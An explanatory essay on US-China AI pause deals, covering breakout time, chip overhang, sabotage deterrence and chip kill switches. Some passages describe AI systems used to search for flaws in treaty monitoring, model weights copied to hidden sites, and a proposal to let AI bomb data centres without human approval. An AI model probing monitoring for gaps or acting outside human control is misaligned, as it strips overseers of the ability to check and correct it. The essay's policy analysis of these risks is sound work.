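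*Is it Actually a Deal?* raises another problem with the threat to destroy data centres. Each government would accept a definite danger, that its main rival could cripple its economy, to reduce a vague one. The rival might also use that power for reasons unrelated to AI. If China's economy relied less on AI than America's did, for example, China might gain from destroying both countries' chips. Governments can detect incoming missiles by radar, but to identify a dangerous AI project they might have to rely on experts who often disagree with each other.

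None of this proves a deal is impossible. The LessWrong review compares Plan A with the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The reviewer thinks the Baruch Plan was not hopelessly far from working, and that the United States and China are now further from a cold war than the great powers were then. But the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. The November 2026 agreement between the United States and China on "minimum guardrails" for AI also falls far short of opening every large data centre to the other side's inspectors. Greenblatt, one of Plan A's authors, thinks the plan is unlikely to happen but worth pushing for, partly because even a worse version of its inspections and open research would help.

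## How fast a state could break out from just below the line

Even if both governments still want to stop when they reach the line, each has to consider the other's breakout time. For AI, this is how long a state that broke the deal would need to get from the permitted level to the forbidden one.

A proposal published in September 2026 would base the limits in an AI pause on breakout time, much as the Iran deal's negotiators set limits so that Iran would need a year to make the material for a bomb. A permitted model would have to be safe, and governments would also consider how soon a skilled, well-funded team could use it to build a dangerous one.

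### Two or three years from danger

The author wants a breakout time of at least two to three years before a state could reach the forbidden level, which is AI that can improve itself without human help or help someone carry out a biological attack. Because AI progress is so hard to forecast, the author would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one year and get four months. The author thinks slow institutions need at least a year to react, since many hold their top-level meetings only once a year, but admits this figure is somewhat arbitrary.

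This margin puts the line below today's best models. In September the author thought developers were only one to two years from AI that fully improves itself. The author's instinct was that governments should destroy the weights (the stored parameters a model needs to run) of at least GPT-6, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since September, so the list would now be longer. MIRI's draft, by contrast, would let people keep every model trained before the deal.

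Governments could order companies to delete their leading models because the companies keep the weights on their own servers, and customers only send questions and receive answers. But anyone can download models that are six to eight months behind the leading ones, and nobody can take those back. The author estimates that a team starting from the best of these would be roughly one and a half to two and a half years from danger. It might need less time, because researchers would remember how they had built the deleted models. Even if inspectors watched a company erase its files, they couldn't be sure that nobody had kept a copy.

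Limits on chips would have to provide the rest of the margin. In the author's example, a pause that permits GPT-6 and a certain number of chips per owner might have the same breakout time as one that permits only the older Fable 5.0 and twice as many chips. The supply of new chips is easier to control than the supply of centrifuges. Most centrifuge parts have at least one Western, one Chinese and one Russian supplier, but only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. It makes about 60 a year, and they cost $200 million to $400 million each. Chips that people already own are harder to control because nobody monitors them well.

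### Why the last stretch is short

The author contrasts AI with uranium, arguing that each pound of enriched uranium takes the same work and that having half of what a bomb needs does not speed up the other half. This is true of the quantity of uranium but not of the degree of enrichment, because most of the work comes before the uranium reaches even 4 per cent. A state at that level therefore needs much less time to reach weapons grade than the percentage suggests, and the author expects a similarly short time with AI.

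Engineers can calculate how much work remains to enrich uranium to weapons grade, but nobody has a formula for how much faster each AI model lets developers build the next one.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the whole road to danger takes six years, and let *x* be the fraction that developers have covered. If they move at a constant speed, a two-year margin puts the line two-thirds of the way along. Now suppose their speed grows as *e*^(3*x*), which makes them about 20 times as fast at the end as at the start. Adding up the time for each remaining step, and scaling the total to six years, gives the time left in years:

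6 × (*e*^(−3*x*) − *e*^(−3)) / (1 − *e*^(−3))

| Share of the road covered | Time left at constant speed | Time left if research speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8 years | 3.2 years |
| 33% | 4 years | 2 years |
| 50% | 3 years | 13 months |
| 67% | 2 years | 6 months |
| 80% | 14 months | 3 months |
| 90% | 7 months | 6 weeks |

If research speeds up, keeping the same two-year margin means setting the line only a third of the way to the dangerous level. A line at 80 per cent leaves only about three months, though it may look cautious because every permitted model is well short of danger.

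The parties would also have to know how far along they were. If they thought they had stopped a third of the way along but had really covered 60 per cent, a breakout would take about nine months instead of two years. They could not fully test how long a breakout takes without carrying one out.

The example also suggests what limits on chips might achieve. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo guessed that ten times as much computing power would make AI research about three times faster, and a tenth as much would make it three times slower. If that held throughout, cutting the number of chips by 90 per cent would let the parties move the line from 33 to 62 per cent and keep their two years. But if the number of chips grew a hundredfold and the line stayed at 33 per cent, the two years would shrink to less than three months.

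### Chips in reserve

Plan A would allow that kind of growth. This was Tom Davidson of Forethought's main criticism in July 2026, when he compared the plan to a city that holds back a fire at its gates while filling its streets with dry wood. Chips and known methods that a deal leaves unused, and that a party could use at once if the deal ended, are usually called overhang.

In Plan A's scenario, the deal holds back new methods from about 2030 while factories keep making chips. Davidson reads the plan's figures as implying that the world's computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. He writes that the planners expect each tenfold increase to make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An intelligence explosion is runaway automated AI research, in which AI systems improve themselves all the way to superintelligence. The table shows how long an explosion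 would take as computing power grows, assuming it would take a year with the chips of 2030. It uses both Davidson's figure and Kokotajlo's lower guess.

| Start of the explosion | Computing power compared with 2030 | Length if tenfold computing power means 3 times the speed | Length if it means 5 times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 41 days | 15 days |
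| 2040 | 10,000 | 4.5 days | 14 hours |

The bottom row is hard to believe. One reader objected that some steps take time however many chips a developer has. If an experiment takes a week to produce its first results, more chips will not produce them any sooner. If such waiting makes up a tenth of the original year, the explosion takes at least five weeks, even with unlimited chips. Another reader argued that present models learn new skills only when developers retrain them, which is slow, so faster thinking would speed up research much less than the table implies. But five weeks is still very little time for governments to react.

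Methods can accumulate as well as chips. Plan A lets companies study new methods as long as they publish them, and an international body decides which ones are too dangerous to use. A cheater could adopt all the banned methods at once. One of the planners replied that compulsory publication discourages companies from paying for such research, since rivals get the results for free. That should slow the accumulation but would not stop it. Meanwhile, more companies and countries would acquire enough chips to attempt a breakout.

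How much this matters depends on how dangerous the alternative is. If an intelligence explosion in 2030 would almost certainly have killed everyone, a faster one in 2040 would hardly be worse. But Davidson thinks the extra chips could make things much worse if a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion and the risk of extinction was only 10 per cent.

Overhang makes each side more afraid of the other. A government that thought its rival could have superintelligence within a week would have a strong reason to act first. But overhang does not necessarily make an unprovoked breakout more tempting. In the earlier game model, a state gains from a breakout only if it is likely to keep control of what it builds, and a faster intelligence explosion gives it less time to be careful.

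### Fewer chips or fewer methods

Davidson would instead begin by stopping the construction of data centres and chip factories, while letting capability rise slowly through better methods. This gives up some safety because new methods might hide a model's reasoning, and secret projects can obtain methods much more easily than data centres. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer but leans towards letting methods improve first because that is easier to reverse. Governments can build more chips later, but would be very reluctant to destroy them if they had built 100 times as many.

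Davidson suggests favouring methods that work well only with huge amounts of computing power, so that leaks are less useful. Many past improvements were of this kind, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. This could weaken a deal that limits methods but not chips, because capability can rise without a new discovery if a known method becomes more valuable as chips multiply. Forethought considers this moderate evidence that limits on methods alone would fail.

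One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, also prefers to restrict the supply of chips and thinks this might gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Governments could even dismantle the chip industry. A defender of Plan A thought this might be as good as the plan, but worried about secret projects. A hidden project with 100,000 chips could give its owner a real advantage in a world without data centres, though it would matter little in a world full of them.

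These proposals all lengthen breakout time by keeping chips scarce. They also give up much of the wealth that Plan A relies on to keep its parties satisfied, so they are closer to an early stop.

### Noticing, deciding and acting

A long breakout time is useful only if it gives governments enough time to notice the breakout, decide what to do and then do it.

Suppose inspectors need three months to notice that something is wrong, governments need another three to confirm it and agree on a response, and the response takes a month to carry out, for a total of seven months. In the example with accelerating research, any line more than about 65 per cent of the way to danger would then be too late. With a line at 80 per cent, the response would arrive four months after the violator had succeeded. If the number of chips had grown a hundredfold since the parties chose a line with a seven-month margin,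 Kokotajlo's guess implies that the margin would have shrunk to about 24 days.

Inspectors could probably reach a site fairly quickly, but deciding what they had found could take much longer. Even with extensive access, METR could not say for certain whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold.

Governments would hesitate partly because many alarms would be false. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that a state tries to break out, and that an alarm sounds in 90 per cent of the years with an attempt and 5 per cent of the years without one. When the alarm sounds, the chance that there is an attempt is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.049), or about 27 per cent. Nearly three alarms in four would be false, so a sensible government would want more evidence before it attacked a nuclear power. If breakout takes two years, the government would have time to wait for that evidence.

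*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes another benefit of a long breakout time. A nation that believes it has time to respond to a rival's AI is less likely to strike first. In the paper's scenario, a leader can either race ahead or agree to preserve rough parity, and a weaker rival can either attack the leader's AI projects or wait. If AI improves gradually, the rival has little reason to attack. If a small lead could suddenly become decisive, waiting may look worse than attacking. A deal that allows AI to get very close to that point would put both sides in the second situation even if neither had cheated.

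Pruet and colleagues also suggest measuring how long a country would need to pool its computing power for a national purpose. They had emergencies in mind, but the measure would also help inspectors, because a state whose chips are serving customers has to reorganise them before it can train a large model. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that builders could make this harder by limiting the connections between chips. A data centre built this way could still answer customers' questions but would be very inefficient at training. Such limits would lengthen breakout time without taking away anyone's present AI, as long as inspectors could make sure that nobody rewired the data centre.

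### Sabotage as a deterrent

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that does not need a treaty. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* explains that they expect great powers to fear for their survival if a rival seems about to build superintelligence alone, and therefore to attack its project. The attacks could range from secret hacking to missile strikes on data centres and power supplies. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which the threat of nuclear retaliation is supposed to deter a nuclear attack.

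Supporters of the argument predict that if neither country can build superintelligence without the other sabotaging the attempt, each will have to develop AI on terms the other will tolerate. They also think governments should strengthen the threat of sabotage. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz found the proposal far from crazy if its assumptions hold, but it relies on several.

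One of those assumptions is that a government can tell when to attack. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that this is harder than the proposal acknowledges. As a comment on *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out, each side can detect a missile launch and knows that the other can too. But an AI project approaching superintelligence may look much like one improving a commercial product. Pruet and colleagues warn that outsiders may find it essentially impossible to see an advance made inside a small data centre.

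A government with weak evidence could hack a project to slow it down and save missiles for a case it was sure about, so that a mistake would do less harm. Supporters also want governments to announce in advance how they would respond to particular actions, so that a rival would know what to avoid. But a hack might delay a project by only a month, and the victim would learn which weaknesses to repair. The victim may also take the hack for the start of a larger attack.

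Countries that announce their responses must still decide what should trigger them. Without an agreement, each country would choose its own trigger, and one might continue a project that it considered harmless and its rival considered a mortal threat. A treaty could help by naming an earlier event that both sides can recognise, such as a training run above an agreed size.

An even clearer trigger would be a state expelling inspectors or switching off their monitors. Monitors are either running or not, so this limit differs from its alternatives in kind rather than degree, as Schelling advised. But an interruption can have an innocent reason. Iran shut inspectors out for a day in 2024, probably because it feared an attack. Other governments can ask for an explanation if breakout takes two years, but they may not dare to wait for one if it takes four days.

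### Destroying chips by agreement

Under Plan A, the countries would prepare the sabotage in advance. Each would have the other's new data centres within reach and hold switches that could disable the chips in them. Davidson describes a version in which American and Chinese chips keep running only while the other country sends them coded messages.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the plan could work without this threat, though at greater risk. The threat is meant for when the deal breaks down and the two sides stop letting each other monitor them. Both would then expect a race, and they would have far more chips than when they signed. Destroying the new data centres would return them to roughly the computing power they started with. Kokotajlo thinks they might otherwise fire missiles at each other's data centres, which could start a world war. He sees prepared switches as a less violent alternative.

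That answers part of Davidson's criticism, because the extra chips would do less harm if someone reliably destroyed them. But destroying them would not restore the situation before the deal, because researchers would still know every method published in the meantime, and a cheater might copy its best model to a hidden site before the other side acted.

Davidson doubts that the threat would work quickly enough, because detection might take days and the explosion could be over by then. A cheater could use millions of AIs as capable as top experts to look for flaws in the monitoring, so Davidson wants all such systems to refuse that work. The cheater might also disable the switches secretly and fly in troops to defend its data centres. To prevent that, both countries would have to keep their forces away from their own data centres abroad. If a third power such as Europe caught up and put some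 data centres within America's reach and some within China's, neither country could stop a European breakout alone.

Even if China could destroy American data centres in time, it might choose not to for fear of retaliation. That fear keeps the peace under nuclear deterrence, but in this case it would protect the side that broke the deal. Mutual destruction of data centres would also weaken China relative to America. The planners let countries keep reserves that match their holdings before the deal, so mutual destruction in 2040 would cut China's computing power from more than half of America's to a tenth.

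Destroying data centres might not be enough either, because surviving chip factories and robots could soon replace them. Davidson concludes that the two countries would have to be ready to destroy most of their physical economies. Nvidia persuaded the American government to relax limits on chip exports, and far more companies would lobby against this.

Davidson suggests making the threat believable by letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for a person to approve. This removes the delay, but also the chance to recognise a false alarm. It would also break the understanding between Trump and Xi that people should always be involved in such decisions. If a deal can be enforced only by giving a machine the authority to start a war, the parties have stopped development too close to the dangerous level of capability.

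### A line that moves or one that stays

Breakout time changes whenever people acquire more chips or find better methods, so a deal built around it needs an adjustable line. The September proposal would let the body that runs the pause lower the permitted level. Suppose the deal permits Model 8, and someone leaks a method that makes AI 20 per cent more efficient. The body could order everyone to destroy Model 8 and return to the weaker Model 7. If someone released a forbidden model for anyone to download, the body could not recall it, but could reduce the number of chips each owner may hold.

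A line that moves like this stays about the same distance from danger, but it is a poor focal point. Two governments that had never spoken would not both think of Model 7, and even experts would disagree about when to move from Model 8. If the number of chips grew a hundredfold, a two-year breakout time would fall to about 81 days on Kokotajlo's guess and 29 days on the figure Davidson uses. A government that wanted to keep its models would prefer the 81-day estimate, and a suspicious rival would prefer the 29-day one. Schelling noticed that bargainers who dislike an obvious outcome can obscure it with details, and an estimate of breakout time has many details they could dispute.

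Lowering the line would also be painful, because hospitals and companies might depend on Model 8 by the time someone leaked the new method. The country that used the model most would lose the most, so its government could reasonably suspect that its rival had leaked the method to cause that loss.

A fixed line avoids these arguments. Everyone can remember 10^24 FLOP, and a state that exceeds it can't blame a change in the forecast. But the line gets closer to danger every year as methods improve. Even if all the parties comply, a breakout that would have taken two years when they signed may later take two months.

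Negotiators could fix the rule and let the numbers change. The rule could be "at least two years from danger", which is as easy to state as the one year that the Iran deal aimed for. The treaty could then reduce the permitted number of chips by a set percentage each year unless both governments agreed to skip a reduction. A government that wanted to keep more chips would need its rival's consent, whereas under MIRI's draft either leading government can block a lasting cut by doing nothing. Governments would also accept an expected cut in chips more easily than a sudden order to destroy a model that their hospitals use.

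Automatic cuts have their own weaknesses. The negotiators would have to guess the right percentage, and needlessly harsh cuts would give a state a reason to leave. A sudden discovery could also make any schedule of cuts too slow. In a comment on *AI 2040*, one reader considered the extreme case, in which researchers find a method so efficient that the American and Chinese governments could each run superintelligence in secret. Breakout time would then be close to zero wherever the parties had put the line. The deal would survive only if both governments feared superintelligence enough not to build it, even though each knew that the other could do so undetected.
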